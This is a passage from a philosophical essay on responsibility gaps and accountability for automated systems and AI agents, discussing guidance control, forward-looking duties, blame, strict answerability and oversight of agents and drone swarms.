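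*Public accountability* applies to officials. The paper adopts Mark Bovens's definition, under which an official must explain and justify her conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question her, pass judgement and impose consequences. This makes abuses of power harder to hide and helps institutions learn from their mistakes. When a government automates its decisions, much of the discretion moves from the officials who dealt with citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Virginia Eubanks found that when software made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits in some American states, private contractors were unable or unwilling to explain why.

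The paper's solution is again to make sure that the right people understand the system, so that public officials, and not only their contractors, are able and motivated to explain it. But somebody must also be entitled to ask for an explanation. If a government keeps the software secret, citizens will not know to ask. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognised in 2018 that preventing responsibility gaps also requires suitable social and legal rules. Without such rules, a system could track the relevant reasons and have a well-informed official in charge, and still nobody would be publicly accountable.

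The fourth kind, *active responsibility*, is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote values that society shares. According to the paper, people can fail to fulfil this duty in two ways. Some do not recognise it, like a manager who sincerely believes that her product makes life more comfortable and that its effects on privacy are somebody else's concern. Others recognise it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it, like soldiers who know the laws of war but misuse a new weapon because they are badly trained or under pressure from their superiors.

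The two conditions seem most useful here. Working out which reasons a system should track can help the manager notice that comfort and privacy conflict, and that dealing with this is partly her job. Tracing requires people who know their role and can carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci compare this with aviation, which has built a culture of safety over many years, and they want companies and governments to develop a similar one for AI.

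Even so, people who are able and motivated to prevent harm do not always do so. Suppose the safety officer in case (d) was supposed to read the reports about the coat. She understood the cars, cared about safety and knew that people would rightly hold her to account, but she was busy and kept putting off reading them until the cars had failed to detect 3,000 people. She met the tracing condition all along and still didn't read the reports, but because she met it, she cannot use not knowing it was her job as an excuse.

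## Can a condition of responsibility be read as an aim for the future?

The safety officer who kept putting off the reports already had a duty to prevent harm before any car failed to detect someone. Guidance control, by contrast, seems to be about the past. Fischer and Ravizza use it to decide whether someone is open to blame for what she has already done, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use it to decide what engineers should build. It would be odd to treat every condition of blame as a goal, since taking someone else's property is a condition of being guilty of theft but that gives nobody a reason to take it.

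People do sometimes aim at a condition of responsibility, though. The parents of the boy who handed over the cake want him to grow up able to see that other people's pain matters and to act accordingly. They value this ability itself. They don't want him to be to blame for anything, but they accept that people will be able to blame him once he has it. Whether engineers can have a similar aim for a car or a weapon depends on what we mean by calling the requirement forward-looking. The word could refer to a duty, a way of justifying blame, or a standard for a machine.

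### A duty, a kind of blame and a standard

Philosophers usually use "forward-looking responsibility" to mean a duty. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, drawing on Ibo van de Poel's 2011 work, explain that someone has a forward-looking responsibility when she has an obligation to do something. Once the time for doing it has passed, she is responsible in the backward-looking sense and becomes a candidate for praise or blame.

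Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, describe the duty more precisely as an obligation to see to it that something happens. They adopt Robert Goodin's view that the responsible person must satisfy herself that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process is working, and step in if it isn't. For example, the director of a bus company must see to it that passengers travel safely, so she has to hire qualified drivers, buy safe buses and have them inspected. If she does this and a storm blows a bus off the road, she may have fulfilled her duty even though people were hurt. But she has failed in it if she neglects these tasks, even if everyone happens to get home safely.

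Blame is forward-looking when it is justified by the good it will do. Suppose the safety officer's colleagues criticise her for ignoring the reports. If they do so to get her to read the next ones, their reason concerns the future, even though they are criticising something she did last month.

A standard for an artefact is forward-looking only in that people use it to decide what to build. For example, if a fleet of cars is required to respond correctly to 99.999% of pedestrians, the cars have no duty to meet that requirement, and there is no point in criticising them if they don't. The tracking condition is a standard of this kind. The tracing condition is partly a standard for an organisation, which must include someone with the right understanding, but its purpose is to put that person in a position to have duties and answer for them.

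Guidance control fits the duty to bring about an outcome quite well. Van de Poel and Sand argue that it is appropriate to give someone such a duty only if she knows of a feasible process that leads to the outcome and can supervise that process well enough to ensure the outcome under normal circumstances. Her supervision must come from a reasons-responsive mechanism of her own, and the outcome must respond to what she does.

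It is hard to say how closely an outcome must depend on a person for her to be responsible for it. Van de Poel and Sand discuss Gunnar Björnsson's example of three people who, unaware of each other, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake. Any two doses are enough to poison it. Given what the others did, none of them could have saved the lake by holding back, so Fischer and Ravizza's test for control over outcomes seems to imply that nobody was responsible. Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker test, which requires only that a person's action would make a difference in some possible situation, such as one where one of the others had stayed at home. They admit that this may be too weak, but we need something like it for large organisations, where three managers may all approve a dangerous product although two votes would have been enough.

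Guidance control is still a condition here, for having a duty as well as for deserving blame. Theories that justify blame by its effects come closer to treating guidance control as an aim.

### Blame without basic desert

Pereboom thinks that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, but he does not want people to stop criticising each other. *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (Caruso, 2014) describes his alternative, in which blame should aim to protect potential victims, reconcile the wrongdoer with the people he has hurt and with the moral community, and improve his character.

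Pereboom adapts Michael McKenna's idea that blame is like a conversation. The guest in hospital asks the host why she served him hazelnuts. She might offer an excuse, a justification or an apology. If she can't excuse or justify what she did, he tries to get her to see that she is too willing to risk other people's health and ought to change. He can tell her that he is hurt and disappointed. Pereboom would prefer him not to express resentment, because he connects resentment with the belief that the wrongdoer deserves blame and thinks it more likely to make her defensive. Pereboom does allow fury when someone has to fight off an attack. He says we share this fury with bears and wolves, and that it involves no belief about what the attacker deserves. In later work, according to a review of *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he describes a stance of moral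 protest, which can be confrontational without being angry, and gives Gandhi and Martin Luther King as models.

On this account, the conversation is supposed to change the host by getting her to recognise a moral reason, so it can work only on someone able to recognise such reasons and act on them. Pereboom therefore explains who is an appropriate target of blame by their responsiveness to reasons, together with our interest in the three aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) classes his view as a forward-looking version of answerability. So an engineer can want to preserve the conditions for moral criticism without believing that anyone deserves to suffer for a mistake.

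Manuel Vargas also justifies blame by its effects, but he is concerned more with the whole practice than with each conversation. In *Desert, Responsibility, and Justification*, Vargas (2015) holds that moral responsibility is based on how taking part in the practice affects people. On his account, praise and blame make people better at noticing moral considerations and governing themselves by them. A girl who at first shares her toys only to avoid a scolding may come to care about being fair. People must have some responsiveness to moral considerations before it makes sense to blame them, and the practice of blaming is meant to give them more. This is a close precedent, from within the theory of responsibility, for reading a condition of responsibility as an aim.

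Older theories of this type held that blame is justified whenever it improves behaviour. Critics objected that punishing a dog for stealing meat may improve the dog's behaviour, although the dog is not responsible for the theft. Vargas hopes to avoid this result by appealing to the fact that dogs cannot grasp moral considerations. *Beyond the Moral Influence Theory* argues that his account is much less distinctive than it looks and has all the defects of the theories he wants to replace. The criticism is fair if responding to moral considerations just means being disposed to behave well, because training can produce that disposition in an animal or a machine. To exclude the dog, Vargas needs to require that responsible agents be able to understand what they are being criticised for.

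### Criticism does not improve a car

Pereboom and Vargas want people to be responsive to reasons because moral criticism works on such people. That gives us no reason to want a self-driving car to be responsive to reasons, since a car that hits a cyclist will not drive any better because the cyclist tells it that it did wrong.

AI agents that can hold a conversation complicate the objection but don't remove it. Baum and colleagues compare them with human subordinates. A manager can ask a human assistant whether he sees why confidentiality matters, and correct him if he has misunderstood. An AI agent will answer the same question, but Baum and colleagues see no guarantee that the conversation will change its underlying dispositions. It might apologise for turning a student away and then turn away another the next day.

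We can instead direct the criticism at the people who can change the machine. The cyclist complains to the manufacturer, an engineer sees that she is right and rewrites the braking software, and the cars begin to brake sooner. The people and cars together have then responded to a moral reason, although no car recognised it. This works only if someone reads the complaint, the engineer has the authority to act on it, and the new software reaches the cars. Baum and colleagues make a similar demand of AI agents, which they call *modifiability*. When a user revises her instructions, the changes must take effect reliably and soon enough to affect the behaviour she reviews next.

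An organisation can, to some extent, take the place of a person in Pereboom's conversation. A company can explain itself, apologise, compensate the cyclist and reform its procedures. But a company that reforms only because a court fined it may be more like the dog. If Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that corporations can respond to moral considerations, it makes sense to criticise the company itself. Otherwise, we have to criticise people inside it.

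This reply preserves a forward-looking purpose for blame, but it doesn't support the tracking condition. How well a system responds to criticism depends on whether people listen and can quickly correct the car's faults. They might do this for a car with crude software, yet be unable to change one that tracks reasons superbly. Criticism also comes after the accident, whereas tracking requires the car to respond while the cyclist is still in front of it. The obvious reason to want that is the cyclist's safety, which has nothing to do with blame.

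The reply gives more support to the tracing condition and suggests a way to improve it. The people concerned need to understand the system and their own position, but they also need to be able to hear from those the system harms and to change the system.

Pereboom's theory offers another model for cases where criticism is useless. He compares dangerous criminals to carriers of a serious disease. We may quarantine carriers even though they are not to blame for being ill, provided we restrict them no more than our safety requires. Similarly, regulators can take a dangerous car off the road to protect people without considering whether it could have responded to reasons.

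### Someone must be responsible first

A duty to build systems that keep people responsible has to belong to someone, such as an engineer, a manager or a legislator. She can have this duty only if she is already a responsible agent. If her responsibility in turn required a well-designed system, we would face a regress:

1. A person is responsible for what a system does only if the system meets the requirement.
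2. So someone ought to make sure that it does.
3. She acts through a system too, such as a company, and is responsible for what she does there only if that system meets the requirement.
4. So someone else ought to make sure that the company meets it, and so on without end.

The regress stops if some people are responsible without anyone having designed a system to make them so. Van de Poel and Sand find such people in Fischer and Ravizza's own theory, which holds that people accept "moral authorship" of what they do at some point in their upbringing, and that all later claims about their responsibility depend on this. An engineer already has this capacity when she arrives at work. If a badly run company keeps information from her or gives her too little time, that may excuse particular mistakes, but she does not lose the capacity.

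Someone had to bring her up, and someone had to bring up her parents. This is no more troubling than the fact that every English speaker learned the language from earlier speakers. Moral agency comes in degrees, as van de Poel and Sand point out, so there need not have been a first fully responsible person, just as there was no first fluent speaker of English.

Sceptics about desert will not easily accept this answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bruce Waller, who thinks that deserving blame would require a godlike power to make ourselves from scratch. Children do not choose their upbringing, so learning to see their actions as their own cannot give them that power. But Waller accepts what he calls take-charge responsibility. Someone who agrees to organise a conference takes charge of inviting the speakers and booking a room. If she fails, whether she deserves blame is a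 separate question. The duty to build good systems requires people who can take charge in this way, so that duty can hold even if nobody has ever deserved blame.

The requirement on systems therefore cannot replace the condition on people, because then nobody would have a duty to carry out the requirement.

The regress also has a practical version. A company that appoints a safety officer should check that she does her job, and then it seems someone should check the people who check her. This regress stops where another layer of supervision would cost more than it is worth, and explaining why doesn't require a theory of responsibility.

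### Taking on a duty before having control

Van de Poel and Sand use the idea of taking responsibility to argue that responsibility can sometimes come before control. They imagine a woman who worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. She cannot install speed bumps or lower the speed limit, so it would be unreasonable to give her the duty of making the streets safe. That duty belongs to officials or the city council. But if they fail to act, she can take on the duty herself and then try to gain the control she needs to fulfil it, by putting up warning signs, organising her neighbours or standing for the council.

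In this case, the condition of responsibility is an aim, because she has taken on the duty and so ought to acquire the control. Van de Poel and Sand require her to have reasonable grounds for believing that she can acquire this control and that she knows, or can find out, how to bring about the result.

They compare taking responsibility with making a promise. Both are usually voluntary, and both create duties that may conflict with the ones a person already has. Taking on extra responsibility is often admirable but not required. It is more likely to be required if the problem is serious and urgent, if the person is unusually able to solve it, and if she is connected with it, for instance because she is partly to blame. All three considerations apply to a company whose cars turn out to be dangerous, since it put them on the road and hardly anyone else can repair them. Such a company therefore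 has an ordinary obligation to acquire control, close to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's duty of moral control.

A company that released a car it could not control, promising to learn how later, would expose people to a danger it could have avoided by waiting. The woman's case does not justify this, because she did not create the traffic and her neighbours are no worse off if her campaign fails. Van de Poel and Sand also warn that attempts to gain control can create new risks. Geoengineering, their example, might help people limit climate change but could have effects that nobody can control.

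A company also cannot simply assign the duty to someone else. Van de Poel and Sand argue that a politician who is given the task of resolving the conflict in the Middle East has a moral responsibility to resolve it only if she accepts the task. A safety driver in a test car does accept her task. But if nobody can stay alert for hours while a machine drives, she cannot acquire the control she lacks, and the company should not ask her to accept the task.

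### Doing better than the standard

If meeting a standard is enough to avoid blame, people have less reason to do better. Suppose a standard allows a company's cars to fail to detect 2,000 pedestrians a year, they actually fail to detect 1,000, and an engineer discovers that a cheap sensor would cut that to 500. If the company will avoid blame either way, it may decide to save the money. It may even prefer that its engineers stop looking for improvements, in case regulators start to demand them.

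A company that reasoned like this would be confusing a standard for its cars with its own duty. On Goodin's account, the people responsible for safety must keep checking and stepping in for as long as the duty lasts, so passing a test in January does not excuse them from investigating a fault in June. They must also buy the sensor if their duty is to protect pedestrians as well as they reasonably can, but not if it is only to keep the misses below 2,000.

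Praise, like blame, can be an incentive. Pereboom thinks we should praise people for exemplary conduct to strengthen the dispositions behind it. A regulator could do something similar by publishing how far each manufacturer exceeds the standard, so customers can choose the safest cars.

More blame might even make cars less safe. *Varieties of responsibility* treats it as evident that people who face blame for product failures become less willing to learn about defects and to take on responsibility for the future. That is plausible for an engineer who finds a mistake in her own work and expects to lose her job if she reports it, but less so for one who hid a fault to protect his bonus, since a promise never to blame anyone would only have made hiding it safer. *Varieties of responsibility* proposes to deal with the conflict by specifying more exactly what innovators are responsible for. One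 way would be to blame people for concealing faults or failing to look for them, but not merely because a product had a fault.

That would still leave cases where a machine injures someone and everybody did what they should have. Baum and colleagues think someone owes the victim an answer even in those cases.

### The secretary agent

They develop this view with the example of the research leader who uses a normative agenda to guide the AI agent that handles her correspondence. The agent can do harm by turning away too many students. It may also send an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, who each had some reason to see it, until confidential work is circulating widely.

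One could design this kind of oversight first and then ask, as a separate question, who is responsible if it fails. Baum and colleagues think that gaps in responsibility can arise from treating the questions separately. They argue that overseeing the agent and fulfilling one's responsibility are the same thing:

1. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation, which comes with a role, to guard against the harms that one's activities impose on others. A driver must guard against collisions, for example, and a surgeon against injuries during an operation.
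2. The normative agenda sets out the reasons that the research leader's roles give her, so her oversight of the agent is also based on her roles.
3. When the activity is using an AI agent, guarding against harm *consists in* setting the agenda, monitoring how the agent follows it, and revising it. Nothing further is required of her in that role.
4. So in overseeing the agent this way, she is simply fulfilling her obligation.

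The argument depends mainly on the claim that nothing further is required. The first two premises show that her obligation and her oversight both come from her roles, but duties that come from the same role can still be different, such as a teacher's duties to mark essays and to attend meetings.

Suppose the research leader knows that her agent may turn students away, so she keeps Tuesday afternoons free for any student who knocks on her door. This guards against that harm without instructing the agent or reviewing its conduct. She might well be obliged to do it if she realised that some students would otherwise have no way to reach her. And if she discovers that the agent has neglected a student for a month, revising the agenda will help the next student, but she also has to make time for this one.

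Baum and colleagues add that her oversight has to be genuine. Going through the motions does not fulfil her obligation, and if nobody can properly oversee the agent, she must not use it. They also limit the claim to her role. The company that supplies the agent and the institution that uses it have their own obligations.

Neither clarification deals with the Tuesday afternoons, which are part of her own role as a supervisor. Baum and colleagues could count them as oversight too, as they do the decision not to use the agent. But then the premise would be true only because "oversight" covers everything she ought to do to protect people from the agent. A safer claim would be that setting and revising the agenda is a large part of her obligation. On that view, though, she could oversee the agent perfectly and still neglect her students, so we would again need to ask separately whether she had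 done everything her role required.

### Duff's principle

Much of what Baum and colleagues want to show depends on a principle they take from R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, rather than on that identity. The principle is that what a person is responsible for afterwards depends on what she was responsible for beforehand. If a swimmer drowns, we expect an explanation from the lifeguard and not from the man selling ice cream on the beach, because it was her job to watch the swimmers. We don't expect her to explain why one of them got sunburnt, because preventing sunburn wasn't her job.

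For the research leader, we should therefore ask whether her agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she reviewed the agent's work as carefully as the risks warranted. We should not ask whether she foresaw the particular message that leaked the manuscript. She uses an agent so that she does not have to think about each message, and if responsibility required foreseeing all of them, nobody would be responsible.

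Duff's principle helps explain how a requirement about the future can relate to responsibility for the past. Someone with a duty to make a system track reasons may have to answer for it later if the system does not. But a standard has this consequence only if someone has a duty to meet it. A law that required cars to be safe without specifying who must make them safe would leave victims unsure who must answer for an unsafe one. The British Automated Vehicles Act avoids this by making one company responsible for each authorised vehicle.

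The principle does not make guidance control unnecessary. If the lifeguard faints just before the swimmer gets into trouble, she still has the duty to watch him, but she cannot respond to any reason, so it would be unfair to blame her.

### Answerable without being at fault

According to Baum and colleagues, the research leader must answer for harm within the scope of her role even if she did everything right. They call this *strict moral answerability*. The word "strict" comes from the law, where people can be liable for a strict offence without intention, recklessness or negligence.

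One of them, Maximilian Kiener, had already developed the idea. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), he illustrates it with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe "agent-regret", the sorrow of someone who wishes that his actions had not contributed to a tragedy. Kiener argues that three claims about the driver are each plausible but cannot all be true, and that strict answerability resolves the paradox. It is the central idea of his later book (Kiener 2025), which extends to the ethics of AI.

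It seems right that the child's parents may ask the driver how fast he was going and whether he was watching the road. They can ask without thinking him guilty, and it would be callous of him to reply that it was none of their business because he was not at fault.

David Shoemaker's account of answerability implies otherwise. He thinks a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgement, so that it makes sense for her to look back and change the way she makes decisions. If the research leader's agenda was flawless, she has nothing to change. Shoemaker also holds that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what she was doing, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable.

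Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The driver had no chance to respond to the child at the moment of the accident, but he had earlier chances to have his brakes checked and to drive slowly near houses. The reasons for these precautions are also the reasons against running people over, so by taking them he was already responding to those reasons. Similarly, the research leader has an opportunity to guard against leaks every time she revises the agenda, even if she could not have foreseen this leak.

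The reply depends on how broadly we describe the harm. When a new winter coat made pedestrians invisible to the cars, the manufacturer had no earlier chance to guard against problems with that coat, but many chances to guard against failures to detect pedestrians. The broader description seems appropriate here. But if we described the harm as "an injury", almost everyone would have had an earlier chance to guard against it. Duff's principle offers a sensible limit, because we can describe the harm in the same terms as the duty. The manufacturer had a duty to make cars that detect pedestrians, so it answers for failures to detect them.

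A person can be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. The research leader may be able to justify what happened, for example by showing that the agent was right to put an urgent grant application before a meeting. She may have an excuse, such as an omission from the agenda that nobody could have expected her to notice. She may also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these applies, she can apologise, and may deserve blame. The people whose interests the agenda was meant to protect, such as her students and collaborators, have the power to demand an answer from her even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent did what it did.

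The supplier of a faulty agent is also answerable. Baum and colleagues argue that each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it, so the research leader and the supplier can each owe the student a complete answer. They conclude that AI agents are more likely to produce an abundance of responsibility than a gap, but this applies only to answerability. They do not claim that someone will always be to blame, and they leave open who should pay compensation.

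Strict answerability also partly addresses the worry about incentives. A company whose cars met the standard might not be to blame for a pedestrian's injuries, but it would have to explain to her why it left out the cheap sensor. If it expects to have that conversation, it has a reason to do better than the standard.

### Luck and paperwork

Luck seems to greatly affect what a person has to answer for. Two research leaders could write identical agendas, and only one might have a student whose situation the agenda failed to cover. Baum and colleagues accept that their account changes where luck enters but doesn't remove it. It now matters whether the agenda happened to anticipate the cases that arose, rather than whether the agent happened to behave well on a given day. They deny that this turns bad luck into fault. Both leaders are answerable for what their agents do, however the cases turn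 out, and the one with the neglected student can still have a good excuse. They add that accepting some luck is part of taking on a role.

This protects the unlucky woman from unfair blame, but she still has to face an angry student and account for what happened, while her colleague, who did exactly the same, never hears a complaint. That may be acceptable, since the lorry driver is in the same position compared with every other careful driver. Still, institutions should recognise that being answerable can be a burden.

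Baum and colleagues also worry about an illusion of control. Agendas, logs and records of reviews can make it look as if someone is in charge of an agent when she just signs whatever appears on her screen. They call this "oversight theatre". They think their account makes it easier to detect, because an agenda that gives reasons looks different from a list of boxes to tick, and a real review examines patterns in the agent's behaviour instead of just storing records. On their account, she also remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion.

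Strict answerability could make the problem worse. Someone who expects that she will have to explain herself has a reason to produce records that will look good later, and a supplier could sell software that writes them for her. Students who ask for an answer would then need help from someone who can tell whether the agenda ever changed what the agent did.

### Competence in place of control

Emergency services face a similar problem with drone swarms that search for survivors after a disaster. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, worries that organisations will turn principles such as meaningful human control into audit trails and checklists that show control only on paper. He also thinks it is unrealistic to base responsibility on control, because this assumes an operator who can always intervene deliberately and with full awareness of the situation, which nobody supervising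 dozens of drones can do.

Longo instead adopts Maureen Sie's "traffic-participation view", which bases responsibility on competent participation in a practice with norms. A competent driver can generally recognise and respond to the reasons that matter on the road without consciously deciding on every movement of the wheel, and others can hold her to the rules. Longo wants organisations to ask whether they keep operators competent in this way and give them useful feedback over time, rather than whether an operator was in control at each moment. He calls the resulting capacity "response-ability".

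Longo's criticism applies to some rules about human oversight, but it is less fair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whom he cites as an example. They do not require anyone to be able to intervene at every moment. Longo rejects that demanding kind of control but keeps the general ability to recognise relevant reasons and respond to them, which is very close to what Fischer and Ravizza mean by guidance control. He therefore keeps most of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by control, under another name.

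Longo adds an account of how people should respond to mistakes. Following Sie, he distinguishes failures of competence, culpable violations and reasonable disagreements about the norms. Suppose an operator fails to send a drone towards a faint heat signal, and a survivor dies. If she was overwhelmed by alerts, the mistake calls for better training or a better interface. If she ignored the signal because her shift was ending, it calls for blame. If she believed that a collapsed school should come first, it calls for a discussion of what the priorities should be. To tell these cases apart, an organisation needs to record the reasons available to the operator at the time as well as the outcome.

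On van de Poel and Sand's approach, someone who lacks control has to acquire it, like the woman in the dangerous neighbourhood. Longo's operator may never have control over each drone, and does not need it as long as she can do her own part well. Longo's approach suits an employee in a large organisation better. But someone still has to make sure that her part is worth doing. This is a duty of the kind van de Poel and Sand describe, and it belongs to the people who design the swarm and run the service.

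Operators may find that duty hard to fulfil. Longo points out that they develop moral judgement by dealing with difficult cases, so a swarm that takes over those cases may leave them unable to judge such cases, although they are still responsible for the results. An organisation that wants to keep its operators competent may have to leave them some decisions that the software would make slightly better, even though this could harm survivors. Simulated disasters could give operators some of that practice without putting anyone at risk.
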